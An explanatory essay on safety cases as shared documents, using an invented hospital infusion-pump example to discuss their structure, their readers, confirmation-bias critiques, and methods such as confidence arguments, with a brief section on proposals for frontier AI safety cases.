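# Safety cases as shared documents: how regulators, developers and researchers read and reuse them

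## What a safety case is and who reads it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in Britain write them for nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms, and engineers elsewhere write them for aircraft, railways and medical devices. Since 2024 researchers have also proposed them for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any important property, such as safety, security or reliability.

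The engineers who write a safety case use it to check their own reasoning, managers use it to decide whether to go ahead, and a regulator uses it to decide whether to let them. Other firms, independent reviewers, researchers and members of the public may read it too, and it often passes from one organisation to another during the life of the system. These readers know different things and have different decisions to make, so it is an open question whether one argument can serve them all.

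### The parts of a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard the ministry writes into its contracts, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be convincing, sound and clear enough to follow, and must show that the system is safe, though only "for a given application in a given environment".

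The last words of that definition matter because nobody can argue that a system is safe in every use. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, invites the reader to try making that argument for a house brick. Whoever writes a safety case therefore has to state the context: what the system is for, where people will use it, and what the argument leaves out, such as sabotage.

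A safety case has three main parts. A claim is an assertion, such as "the valve closes when the power fails". Evidence is the data or analysis the author relies on, such as test results, calculations or accident records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and Kelly found that authors often neglect it. In the cases he reviewed, authors might supply hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident) but hardly explain what these showed about safety, so readers had to guess at the argument. He concluded that a company can own a document called "the Safety Case" and still have no safety case. Kelly based this on his own reviewing and on talking to other practitioners, and he gives no figure for how common the problem is.

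An assumption is something the author takes to be true without evidence for it. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's online guidance for its project teams, accepts that early cases will contain several assumptions because trials haven't taken place yet. If evidence will never replace an assumption, the guidance asks people with direct knowledge of the subject to review and agree it early, before the report that depends on it is submitted for signature.

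### An invented example: a hospital infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse sets. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell one for giving strong painkillers to adults on general hospital wards. The main danger is an overdose, which can stop the patient's breathing. A real safety case would also cover dangers such as air in the line or too little of the drug.

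The manufacturer relies on design limits, an alarm, and staff who hear it. The limits cap the rate at which the pump can physically deliver the drug, which rules out a sudden flood. A slower overdose remains possible if the pump runs faster than the nurse intended. The alarm sounds when the delivered rate drifts away from the set rate, and a nurse who hears it stops the pump before the extra dose does harm. As a tree, the argument looks like this:

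```
CLAIM 1: Patients are acceptably safe from overdose by the pump
 |   Context: adults on a general ward, painkillers on an approved list
 |
 +-- STRATEGY: argue over each protection between a fault and harm
      |
      +-- CLAIM 2: Design limits cap the flow of the drug
      |     Evidence: bench tests and analysis of the flow limiter
      |
      +-- CLAIM 3: The alarm sounds when the flow departs from the set rate
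      |     Evidence: alarm tests with deliberately introduced faults
      |
      +-- CLAIM 4: Staff hear the alarm and stop the pump in time
            Evidence: trial with nurses on a simulated ward
            Assumption: a trained nurse is always within earshot
```

Engineers often draw such trees in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York. In GSN, a claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, a strategy is shown in a parallelogram, and a piece of evidence is a "solution" in a circle. Engineers start with the top goal and break it into smaller goals until evidence can support each one directly. Kelly, who helped to develop GSN, reports that companies using it found from experience that developers, assessors and certifiers understood the argument better and agreed on it sooner.

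The steps in the tree vary in strength. ASEMS ranks arguments in three grades, and the pump's safety case has one of each. If the flow limiter physically cannot open beyond a certain point, the cap on the flow follows from the design, and the argument is deductive. The alarm tests support an inductive argument, since the engineers extrapolate from the faults they introduced to faults they did not. The earshot assumption rests on judgement, perhaps that of an experienced ward manager, which ASEMS ranks lowest. The weakest part of the manufacturer's case therefore concerns the hospital, which the manufacturer does not control. For the hospital, the assumption is a condition of use, meaning something the receiving organisation must do or ensure for the supplier's argument to hold.

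A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in the case. The pump offers an example of each:

- Nurses close the doors of side rooms at night and may not hear the alarm. This is a reason to doubt Claim 4.
- The engineers tested the alarm in a quiet laboratory with new batteries. This is a reason to doubt that the evidence for Claim 3 applies on a ward.
- A nurse may type in the wrong rate. The pump then delivers exactly what the nurse set, within the design limits, and no alarm sounds. Claims 2, 3 and 4 can all be true while the patient receives an overdose, so this is a reason to doubt the inference from them to Claim 1.

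The third is the hardest to find, because further testing of the limiter or the alarm would not reveal it. An author who records a defeater can then answer it, change the design, or leave it open for readers to see.

Defence practice has a narrower term, "counter-evidence", for evidence that could refute a specific safety claim. Under ASEMS, people should look for it by challenging the arguments and trying to refute them throughout the life of the system. If evidence turns up against an argument that everyone had accepted, they should question the whole case. GSN long had no agreed symbols for such challenges. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists a "dialectic" notation for them among the additions.

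### The readers and their decisions

The duty holder is the organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk. For the pump's use on the ward, this is the hospital. (In the defence standard, a duty holder is an individual with a personal duty of care.) An outside reviewer is any person or body that examines the case, other than its author or the regulator.

| Reader | Decision | What this reader looks for in the pump case |
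|---|---|---|
| Author: the manufacturer's safety engineers | What to redesign or test next, and when the argument is good enough | Gaps between the claims, and claims without evidence |
| Duty holder's managers: the hospital's executives | Whether to use the pump and accept the remaining risk | What the hospital must provide, and what could still go wrong |
| Operators: ward nurses | How to use the pump on this shift, and when to stop it | Limits on use, the meaning of each alarm, how fast to respond |
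| Firm that builds the system into a larger one: the supplier of a ward monitoring network | Whether and how to connect the pump | How the pump signals an alarm, and how that signal can fail |
| Outside reviewer: an independent safety assessor | Whether to endorse the argument or object to it | Defeaters that the author missed |
| Regulator: the medical devices authority | Whether to allow the pump on the market | Proof that the manufacturer understands why the pump is safe, with the test records behind it |
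| Researcher: someone who studies pump accidents | Whether the case supports a more general conclusion | Methods and data in enough detail to compare with other pumps |
| Public: patients and their families | Whether to trust the pump or demand changes | A plain account of the dangers and of who answers for them |

The pump's safety case assumes that a nurse is always within earshot, and that assumption means something different to almost all of its readers. The manufacturer's engineers need it to complete the argument. Hospital managers will see a staffing cost, and nurses will see a rule about where they may go during a shift. The network supplier could make the assumption unnecessary by relaying the alarm to a handset, or make it false by muting the pump's own speaker. A regulator will ask whether real wards meet it. Relatives may assume that somebody is always listening without knowing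 that the safety argument depends on this.

ASEMS, which is official defence guidance, covers some of these differences. It says that the person who approves a safety case report needs a concise summary of how strong and complete the arguments are, while a regulator needs considerably more technical detail and references to the underlying documents. Operators need information for decisions on the spot, such as whether to use equipment outside its design limits.

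The duty holder's decision is separate from the author's conclusion. British law generally requires organisations to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing the risk against the trouble, time and money needed to reduce it further. Under the Ministry of Defence standard, a contractor supplies the safety case to support that judgement, but only the accountable person can make the judgement. The author may conclude that the system is not safe enough. Under ASEMS this is a valid outcome, and the duty holder decides whether to use the system anyway.

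A regulator reads a safety case more like an examiner, trying to determine whether the applicant really understands what makes the system safe. Eaton (2013), who assessed cases for air traffic systems at the UK Civil Aviation Authority, described the job in *Transferable Safety*. The regulator may reject a case because it is illogical or incomplete, or because he can rebut it from his own knowledge, but he is not allowed to repair it by adding his own arguments. The company still owns the risk after the regulator approves the case.

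Outside reviewers, researchers and the public depend on others for access to a safety case. In British defence projects, the ministry appoints the independent safety auditor, and the contractor must give that auditor reasonable access to the safety information. If export controls or similar restrictions could limit that access, the contractor must warn the ministry early. Under ASEMS, project teams should generally make unclassified safety documents available to other government departments, safety regulators and "authorised public representatives", a list that does not name researchers.

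### From nuclear power to AI, and Cullen's order of readers

Safety cases grew out of British nuclear practice. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) begins its history of them with the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. At Britain's later gas-cooled power stations, the operating company had to prepare a safety case for every operation that affected nuclear safety, and its internal safety division assessed each case independently. The limits identified in each case became the station's operating rules, which the regulator approved.

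Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. The first of his 106 recommendations was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. According to the minister's summary in Hansard (1990), the record of UK parliamentary debates, no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its case, and existing ones should follow as urgently as practicable. The resulting regulations came into force on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain. Operators had mostly claimed safety by showing that they met the regulator's detailed rules, but the new regulations required them to make the argument themselves.

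Cullen also put the company before the regulator as a reader. The company makes the assessment first to assure itself that its operations are safe, and second to show this to the regulator. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reproduces passages from his report that show he wanted the later checks to follow the same order. The operator should "satisfy itself by means of regular audits" that its staff follow the safety management system. The regulator should then review a selection of those audits and carry out more of its own as it sees fit. Eaton gives the same order for aviation, where a safety case has to convince the company that provides the service and then explain the reasons for that belief to a regulator or a court.

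The order affects what people write. A company has a reason to record its doubts if it wants to find out whether its platform is safe, but a reason to leave them out if it mainly wants permission to operate. Thompson and Taylor, two safety consultants, believe that offshore practice has shifted towards seeking permission. They describe a growing perception that operators now write to comply with regulations, which had increased from 17 to 41, and they object that the rules bring details of lavatories and room temperatures into a document about major accidents. Their figures show the increase in regulations, but it is harder to tell whether operators have stopped using safety cases to assure themselves, and on that point the consultants offer professional opinion.

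Other industries also adopted the method. In 2003, Kelly listed projects that had used GSN, including the Eurofighter's avionics, the extension of London Underground's Jubilee line and air traffic control in Sweden. In 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance asking infusion pump makers to submit safety cases. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico that April, the European Union extended the safety case requirement to offshore oil and gas across its member states. In 2024, researchers and AI developers began discussing safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, although they do not all mean the same thing by "safety case".

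### The whole case and the report that summarises it

People use "safety case" both for the entire body of argument and evidence and for the document that summarises it. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes the two by calling the summary a safety case report. Contractors must write the report so that a reader could, in principle, follow it to the complete case.

Many readers never read the whole safety case, and the ministry may not receive it. According to a note in the standard, if the ministry wants to hand maintenance of a system to another firm, the contract must explicitly provide for delivery of the case. ASEMS adds that nobody can approve the body of evidence itself. Approvers sign the report, which describes the case at one moment, and the evidence may change afterwards.

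Some readers see only a summary made for a particular purpose. The Ministry of Defence's *DEF STAN 00-056 Part 02*, the guidance that accompanies the standard, describes two such summaries. A command summary condenses the safety case report for the person who manages the risk in service. An "information set safety summary" goes to the firm that builds a product into something larger. It covers dangers that the supplier can describe but cannot assess without knowing how others will use the product. In the guidance's example, the maker of an off-the-shelf winch can state its load limits and warn that it may stick or trap a hand. Only the people who fit the winch to a lifeboat can judge the risk to life at sea, and they may decide to put a guard around it. The lifeboat system may then have a safety case report while the winch has none of its own.

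British offshore regulation, by contrast, requires a self-contained document with everything a reader needs to judge whether the operator meets the regulations. Thompson and Taylor describe the result as a document of 800 to 1,000 pages, in which specialists in corrosion, wells, electrical systems and many other fields each expect their own level of detail. They doubt that it can serve both the regulator and the workforce, and suggest a second, "light" version for non-specialists. The defence standard allows both approaches. It recommends a single safety case where possible, but warns that a single case can grow too large to understand.

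Shorter versions have their own drawback, because whoever prepares one decides what its readers will know. Suppose the hospital gives its nurses a one-page card on the infusion pump that explains the alarm but leaves out the assumption about earshot. A nurse who has read only the card may close the door of a side room at night without knowing about the assumption, even though it is in the manufacturer's full case and the regulator has read it.

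## Why one document might serve several groups, and why it might not

A nurse with a one-page card and a regulator with the full safety case have different versions of the same argument. How much harm this does depends on what they need to agree on. Sociologists and historians of science have described groups that worked together for years while agreeing on little, and some AI researchers hope that safety cases can support this kind of cooperation. But Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warns that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find support for that conclusion, and that readers may adopt their mistakes.

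### Boundary objects and trading zones

A boundary object is something that several groups use but each interprets differently. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989, in a paper on the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley. Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, wanted animal specimens to test his ideas about evolution and the environment. Amateur naturalists and Annie Alexander, who funded the museum, wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared, while trappers wanted to earn money.

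These people worked together without sharing a theory of evolution. Grinnell gave collectors strict rules for preserving each animal and recording where and when they caught it. A trapper could then earn money from a labelled skin that Grinnell used as data. Similarly, the collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites and the biologists' maps showed ecological "life zones", but both had the same state border. For Star and Griesemer, a boundary object must be flexible enough to meet each group's needs but consistent enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing.

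By 2010 scholars were calling all sorts of things boundary objects, and Star published an article on the limits of the idea. She argued that groups must use a boundary object to get work done, and that its form must suit that work. Differences in interpretation were not enough, since people can interpret anything differently. She thought the idea was most useful at the scale of organisations. She also described groups moving back and forth between a vaguer common version, which connects them, and precise versions that each group works on for its own purposes.

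British defence practice is rather like this, with one safety case and separate summaries for commanders and for firms that build the product into something larger. The comparison with the museum is imperfect, though, because a nurse who never learns of the earshot assumption can make the pump manufacturer's argument false, whereas a trapper who never learned what a life zone was did no damage to the collection. Conditions of use therefore correspond to Grinnell's labels, in that all readers need to understand them the same way, even if they differ about much of the rest.

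The historian Peter Galison developed a related idea, the trading zone, in *Image and Logic* (1997), a study of twentieth-century physics. A trading zone is a setting where groups with different theories and standards of proof exchange particular things without merging. Peoples who trade often develop a pidgin, a simplified language for trading, which may grow into a full language, or creole. Galison saw something similar in wartime work on radar. Theoretical physicists helped radio engineers design microwave circuits and picked up the engineers' habit of describing a component by its inputs and outputs. After the war, some of the physicists brought that habit into quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact.

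GSN could be such a pidgin, because a doctor and a software engineer can both learn its few symbols. But people who share a word may not notice that they mean different things by it. *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass*, a paper in NASA's archive, finds that safety engineers use "evidence" for processes of finding things out, for the resulting information, and for documents. In the pump's safety case, the word could mean the alarm test, the finding that the alarm sounded, or the test report. A hospital may be satisfied with the finding while the regulator wants to examine the test.

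### A meeting point for AI research

In 2024 a group of AI safety researchers proposed the safety case as a boundary object for their field. They divided the field into applied scientists, who test and adjust existing models, and basic researchers, who look for general theories of how they behave. People who make and enforce policy form another group. Applied scientists would construct a safety case from evaluations and experiments. Basic researchers would use it as a source of questions, since it exposes assumptions that nobody can yet justify. Policymakers would treat it as an element of legislation, and regulators would need to understand the argument well enough to enforce the law.

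The researchers expect some basic research to fit into a safety case more easily than the rest. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, has an obvious use there. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, addresses safety directly, but applied scientists find its language largely opaque, so somebody has to translate it. Physicists and neuroscientists may have useful methods without knowing that AI safety needs them. Computational mechanics, a theory from physics, was one such method until outsiders showed that it could help interpretability.

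This scheme leaves out the managers who decide whether to release a model, the model's operators and the public. It mostly describes how people might produce safety cases, with little about what happens when a reader has to act on one.

The researchers also acknowledged that, with present knowledge, applied scientists cannot make a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI systems with correspondingly high risks. They compared the situation to estimating the risk of a nuclear reactor without nuclear physics. Because strong safety cases for such systems are hypothetical, it is unclear whether they can coordinate anyone.

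A safety case can help groups coordinate to some extent even before it is written, because people often coordinate around plans. The researchers give the example of American nuclear regulation, which requires engineers to show that a new reactor design has a theoretical frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Official guidance describes acceptable methods of analysis and how to document them. A reactor team can therefore divide up the work before writing any of the safety case, since everyone knows roughly what it must contain. The AI proposal left the details of its future safety cases to later work, so it gives the groups much less to plan around.

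A real object also lets people discover that they disagree. The researchers describe how string theorists and mathematicians calculated the same number by different methods and got different answers. Each side had reason to check the other's method, and a lasting collaboration followed. If both sides had only planned to calculate the number, nobody would have noticed the conflict. An interpretability researcher and a legislator could likewise support "safety cases" for years while imagining documents with little in common. A partial draft about one model and one danger would probably help them more than the ideal would, because either could point to a line in it and object.

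### Leveson's objection

Leveson's criticism applies even if the safety case exists and everyone understands it. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, limits "safety case" to an argument for why the system is safe. This definition matters because her criticism is about starting from that conclusion. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, summarises Leveson's main worry as confirmation bias, in which people seek evidence for a conclusion they have already reached and tend to ignore information against it. Leveson also criticises companies that write the safety case after finishing the design or treat it as paperwork.

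Even an honest engineer can have this bias. The engineer who writes the infusion pump's safety case starts with a tree whose top box already states that patients are acceptably safe from overdose. Her job is to fill in the boxes below, so she looks for a test that supports each claim. Once every branch ends in evidence, the tree looks complete and she stops. It has no branch for the nurse who types in the wrong rate, and nothing about the exercise prompts her to add one. If the company has already built the pumps, a new reason for doubt is also very expensive, which gives her a further motive not to find any.

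Readers then begin from what she selected. The regulator can check whether the alarm tests support the claim about the alarm, and the hospital can check its staffing, but both may overlook the wrong rate because the document omits it. Several people reading the same argument therefore do not provide independent checks. A clear and orderly case could make this worse by giving them less reason to look elsewhere. If Leveson is right, the single coherent argument that lets organisations share a safety case also passes its author's blind spot on to each of them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar objection to safety cases for AI.

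Other writers describe the same danger without attributing it to one person's bias. According to *Probative Blindness*, a paper in the University of York's research archive, safety work can raise confidence more than its findings about real problems justify, even when skilled, well-meaning engineers do it. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Its example is the British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, whose safety case the official inquiry condemned.

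### Replies from safety engineers

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept part of this in *Safety Cases*. They work at the University of York, where GSN originated, so they have reason to defend the method. They reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the premise that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development. But they call the risk of confirmation bias credible and worth considering.

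They refute only the claim that safety cases always come late, but engineers who favour safety cases have said that many do. In *Safety Case Development* (1995), Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported from their experience in four industries that companies often treated the safety case as a matter of presentation after construction. Thirty years later Hawkins, one of the three York authors, still listed after-the-fact assurance among the weaknesses of current practice.

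Hawkins thinks authors can correct the bias by changing how they work, without any new notation. He suggests they treat the top claim as a proposal and, each time they add a level to the tree, look for reasons the new claims might be false before going further. His insulin pump example makes the procedure clear, but it would take a comparison between teams to show that engineers who follow it find more dangers. The SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, also treats bias as a practical problem and includes a topic paper on avoiding it in its *Assurance Case Guidance*. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and says researchers have shown that an untainted safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

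Some practitioners deny that bias is much of a problem. White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a mailing-list exchange on system safety, admits that an author sets out to argue for safety, but adds that the author can claim only what the evidence supports. This is a weak defence, because a biased author also judges what the evidence supports. Peter Ladkin made a better argument in the same exchange. He knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities, who do not require a safety case, and to authorities who do, and he saw no systematic bias in the assessors. This is one person's impression, and it concerns assessors, whereas Leveson's theory begins with authors. If the same biased document went to both kinds of authority, he would have seen no difference between them.

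Wilkinson, a former regulator, would instead rely on regulators to challenge safety cases rigorously. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he grants that Leveson's points about confirmation bias are important, and says they are why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on such challenge. He worked for the HSE from 1991 to 2001 and helped to develop the offshore regime, so he knows it well but is hardly neutral. This safeguard depends on regulators knowing things that are not in the safety case. Habli and colleagues mention a reported imbalance in skills between the people who develop safety cases and those who assess them. Where the assessors are less skilled, they may catch errors in the argument but miss dangers it leaves out.

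Wilkinson and Leveson also disagree about accident rates. Wilkinson quotes Leveson as writing that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". He objects that she gives no source and that the published North Sea figures do not support her claim. The figures he cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regulations came into force, so they cannot show whether the regulations made accidents more or less common. He concedes that major accidents are rare and that nobody can easily separate the effect of a safety case from everything else that changed.

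The alternatives to safety cases have no better record. Wilkinson points out that a regulator who issues detailed rules in effect promises that anyone who follows them will be safe. That promise needs evidence too. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, found that aviation software has a good safety record but that little is known about whether the standards for such software "work", or even what working would mean. Leveson's objection is a reason to doubt safety cases, but it cannot by itself show that rules would do better.

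### Conflicting ideas of what a safety case is for

Graydon, a safety researcher at NASA, argued in a 2017 paper, "The many conflicting visions of 'safety case'", that experts don't agree on what a safety case is supposed to do, although the dispute over shared documents assumes that people know. In another paper that year, he sorted the experts into schools of thought. Habli and colleagues take up this finding and ask whether one document can simultaneously do everything its supporters promise.

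The promises are certainly varied. Habli and colleagues list seven, which an earlier NASA study had collected from publications and interviews. Supporters say that assurance cases:

- succeed where they are suitable
- are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone
- allocate responsibility better
- organise information better
- meet modern certification challenges
- offer an efficient route to certification
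- provide a practical way to establish due diligence, meaning proof that a company took proper care.

Some of these purposes conflict. A company that wants proof of proper care for a future court case has a reason to include everything it did, but if it also wants to organise information for its operators, it has a reason to leave most of that out. The infusion pump's manufacturer might want both, and would then have to favour one group of readers or write more than one version.

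Wilson and colleagues wrote that the people involved in a safety case often have conflicting requirements, which makes its purpose ambiguous and confuses its reasoning and evidence. For instance, a customer trades safety off against cost and function, while a regulator cares mainly about safety. These engineers thought the ambiguity damaged the argument, whereas Star and Griesemer's theory of boundary objects holds that loose meaning lets groups cooperate.

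Both observations could be correct, because a safety case has to make an argument and a museum specimen does not. Looseness about what readers want a safety case for may do no harm, but looseness in the argument itself may do a lot. The same engineers' experience supports this. They had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument, which was often convincing once they had found it. Much of the knowledge a case depended on was never written down, and only a few key people had it. Readers within the project can ask those people, but readers at another organisation usually can't.

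### From whether it works to how it works

Habli and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, and that the field risks "a crisis of legitimacy". They do not infer that safety cases fail. They think "whether safety cases work" is too crude a question, and that people should ask whether a safety case regime is better than the alternatives, and if so where, when and how.

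A variance theory states that one thing changes with another, for example that hospitals which demand safety cases have fewer overdoses. A process theory describes the steps in between. With an infusion pump, for instance, writing down that staff will hear the alarm might make an engineer wonder whether they will. She visits a ward at night and finds the side-room doors closed, so the company adds a handset that relays the alarm, and nurses arrive sooner. Researchers can look for each of these steps even if overdoses are too rare to count.

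Supporters of safety cases have mostly made claims of the first kind. Graydon later turned these into more testable hypotheses, roughly that a given form of argument is more valuable to a given reader than some alternative. Habli and colleagues welcome the hypotheses but object that they leave out the type of system and the setting in which people develop it. Researchers can rarely hold these factors constant, because few companies would pay to assure the same system twice.

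They also reject the usual method of testing a theory against the possibility of no effect, because a safety case always has some effect, if only by taking money from other safety work. They want researchers to compare rival theories instead, including some that are quite negative about safety cases. One useful result, they suggest, would be finding that a benefit appears only when authors expect a regulator to review the case rigorously. Another would be finding that designers change their minds in response to contradictions in the argument only if they respect the people who found them.

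### Predictions that evidence could test

The theories from sociology are about whether groups can work together using a safety case, while Leveson's is about whether the safety case is correct. A hospital, manufacturer and regulator could cooperate smoothly around a safety case that is wrong, and a correct one could fail because nobody on the ward understood it. So evidence that organisations pass safety cases along smoothly does not count against Leveson's theory, and evidence that authors are biased does not show that the groups misunderstand each other. The theories still lead to different expectations on several points.

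| Question | If groups can cooperate around one safety case | If readers inherit the author's bias | Evidence that could help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must readers agree on what the case is for? | No, as long as they understand the conditions of use in the same way | Agreement gives no protection, since they may share the same error | Interviews and handover records that reveal what each group thought it had to do |
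| What does a clearer argument do? | It helps each group find what it needs | It raises confidence more than it helps readers notice a missing danger | Experiments that give some readers a case with a planted omission and others only the raw evidence |
| Do more kinds of reader help? | Yes, because each knows things the author does not | Only if they look beyond the document | Review records that show who found each fault and how |
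| What changes if authors look for danger first? | Little in how the groups cooperate | Authors find dangers that they would otherwise have missed | Experiments with two groups of authors and the same system |

Wilkinson's reply also implies that safety cases should contain fewer serious omissions where authors face a knowledgeable regulator. A message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* restates Leveson's criticism as the claim that people running a safety case regime wrongly conclude that a system is acceptably safe more often than people who check off specific precautions. Companies that take the same equipment through both kinds of regime, as Ladkin described, would offer a good test. Researchers would need to know which approvals later proved mistaken, and the assessors would need to work from different documents.

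Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that compares a GSN safety case, a hazard log and the records that an aviation standard requires. It would measure how well engineers understood how software failures contribute to danger, then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. They suggest that a more rigorous and explicit argument may make little difference for a familiar problem, such as wheel brakes on a piloted airliner, but considerably more for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. Too much formal mathematics might undo the benefit by making it harder for the groups to communicate. They admit that the study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it. They consider case studies inside real projects more practical, but these depend on companies giving researchers access.

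## Engineering methods for several readers and for handover

The study of aircraft software that Habli and colleagues sketched would take at least five years, and companies have to write safety cases in the meantime. Engineers have mostly developed their methods by reasoning from problems they had met and trying them on examples. Some of these methods help readers with different questions use the same safety case. Others are for handover, when one organisation passes all or part of a system to another.

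### Separating the safety argument from the confidence argument

Suppose the engineer writing the infusion pump's safety case cites the alarm tests to show that the alarm works. When a reviewer asks whether the test equipment was accurate, she adds a calibration certificate. Then she adds the technicians' qualifications and a description of how the company controls its documents. All of this is relevant, but none of it prevents an overdose, and a hospital manager has to read past it to find out what does.

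In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues blamed such sprawl on authors including anything that could possibly bear on safety, which leaves them no reason to stop adding material. They proposed writing two linked arguments. The safety argument explains how the system controls each danger, and the confidence argument gives reasons to believe the safety argument and its evidence. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, also wanted safety cases to be short and readable.

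The author writes the safety argument first. Everything in it must have a direct role in the chain of events that leads to harm, and every claim must be about the system or its parts. For example, "the limiter caps the flow" is allowed, but "the technicians were well qualified" is not. Test reports may appear only as evidence or context.

The author then looks for the places where the safety argument asks readers to take something on trust. There are three kinds:

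- An asserted inference is a step from lower claims to a higher one. The pump's safety case asserts that Claims 2, 3 and 4 are together enough to support Claim 1.
- An asserted context is a statement of the setting or an assumption, such as the assumption that a trained nurse is always within earshot.
- An asserted solution is a use of evidence, such as the use of the alarm tests to support Claim 3.

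In a GSN diagram, each of these is a line between two boxes. The author puts a small black rectangle on the line, called an assurance claim point, and gives it a name that leads to a separate confidence argument. That argument has to persuade a sceptical reader that there are good reasons to believe the assertion, that the author has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that the gaps are small enough to accept. For the last of these, the author can argue that contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or that it would do little damage to the rest of the safety argument. For the invented pump, one such link might look like this:

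```
SAFETY ARGUMENT                    CONFIDENCE ARGUMENT

CLAIM 3: The alarm sounds
when the flow departs from
the set rate
   |
   ■ Point A - - - - - - - - - ->  Why trust these tests for Claim 3?
   |                                 Reasons: faults chosen from service
Evidence: alarm tests with             records; calibrated equipment
deliberately introduced faults       Gaps: quiet laboratory; new batteries
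                                     Why the gaps are acceptable:

(nothing yet)
```

The last entry is empty, and Hawkins and colleagues give four ways to deal with such a gap. The engineer could change the design, perhaps by adding a second speaker, or change how people use the pump, perhaps by requiring mains power. She could add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or strengthen the confidence argument by repeating the tests on a noisy ward with old batteries. She could collect evidence forever, so her effort should reflect how likely the assertion is to be false and how much harm would follow if it were.

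Their insulin pump example shows how far this can go. One assurance claim point concerns the document that describes the pump's design, and one gap is that the word processor may have corrupted it. They accept this gap because nobody has reported such a fault in the software and because tests on the real pump would reveal the discrepancy. They concede that nobody can examine every assertion in a large safety case this way, and say that authors should start with the ones that matter most for reducing risk.

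They also want authors to look at the confidence arguments together, in case several lines of argument share a weakness. If the pump's engineers ran both the alarm tests and the trial with nurses in quiet rooms, background noise could undermine both Claim 3 and Claim 4. An author who examined the points one at a time might accept the gap at each without noticing that it affects both claims.

The evidence that the separation helps is weak. Its inventors report from preliminary experience that arguments became clearer and the core safety argument became smaller. But moving material out of the core almost automatically makes it smaller, and a method's inventors are not the best judges of its clarity. The separation probably suits reviewers best, because they can go straight to the points with weak support. A manager who reads only the safety argument will see a tidy list of protections but not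 the doubts, which are in another document, and the black rectangles look the same whether the arguments behind them are strong or weak.

### A third argument, and a long list of readers

The SCSC took up this separation in its 2021 guidance and added a third part, the conformance argument, which explains why the author believes that the system meets a standard or regulation. It starts from the requirements instead of from the dangers. The author may not use it to claim that the risk is low enough, because that claim belongs in the safety argument. Where another part of the case already covers a requirement, the conformance argument should refer to that part instead of repeating it.

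A separate conformance argument is useful because standards need interpretation. A company may follow the wording of a requirement but miss its purpose, or apply a standard outside the industry that wrote it. If the company writes down how it interpreted each requirement, a regulator can disagree with the interpretation. Under the guidance, meeting a standard is never enough by itself to show that a system is safe.

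The guidance names 18 kinds of interested party, including maintainers, insurers and shareholders, but does not specify what their interest is. It also groups readers into developers, recipients, assessors and affected people such as members of the public. It does not match readers to arguments, for example by assigning safety to managers and operators, confidence to reviewers and conformance to regulators. It recommends legible type, defined terms and diagrams that suit the intended readers. It also recommends diagrams over text alone, though experiments are needed to test whether they work better. An author who follows all this advice still has to work out what an insurer or a patient needs to know. Authors, reviewers and assessors of assurance cases agreed the guidance, so it may be weakest on other kinds of reader.

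### Improving the process instead of the notation

The remedy for confirmation bias that Hawkins proposed, looking for challenges each time the tree gains a level, belongs to a six-stage method that he says needs no new notation:

1. Draft one level of the safety argument.
2. Look for challenges to it.
3. Decide how to answer each challenge.
4. Carry out those answers, then return to the first stage for the next level.
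5. Have people who did not write the safety case review it.
6. Monitor the system in use and update the safety case.

The third stage matters most for handover. An author can answer a challenge by rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, or adding a confidence argument. The other two answers concern the system in use. The author can require monitoring to detect contrary evidence, or write an operational argument, which covers claims that hold only if the operator takes certain actions. An "operational claim point" on the diagram leads to the operational argument, much as an assurance claim point leads to a confidence argument. Operators can follow these marks to the parts that concern them. Hawkins and two colleagues had introduced the operational claim point only a year earlier, so his method relies on some recent notation.

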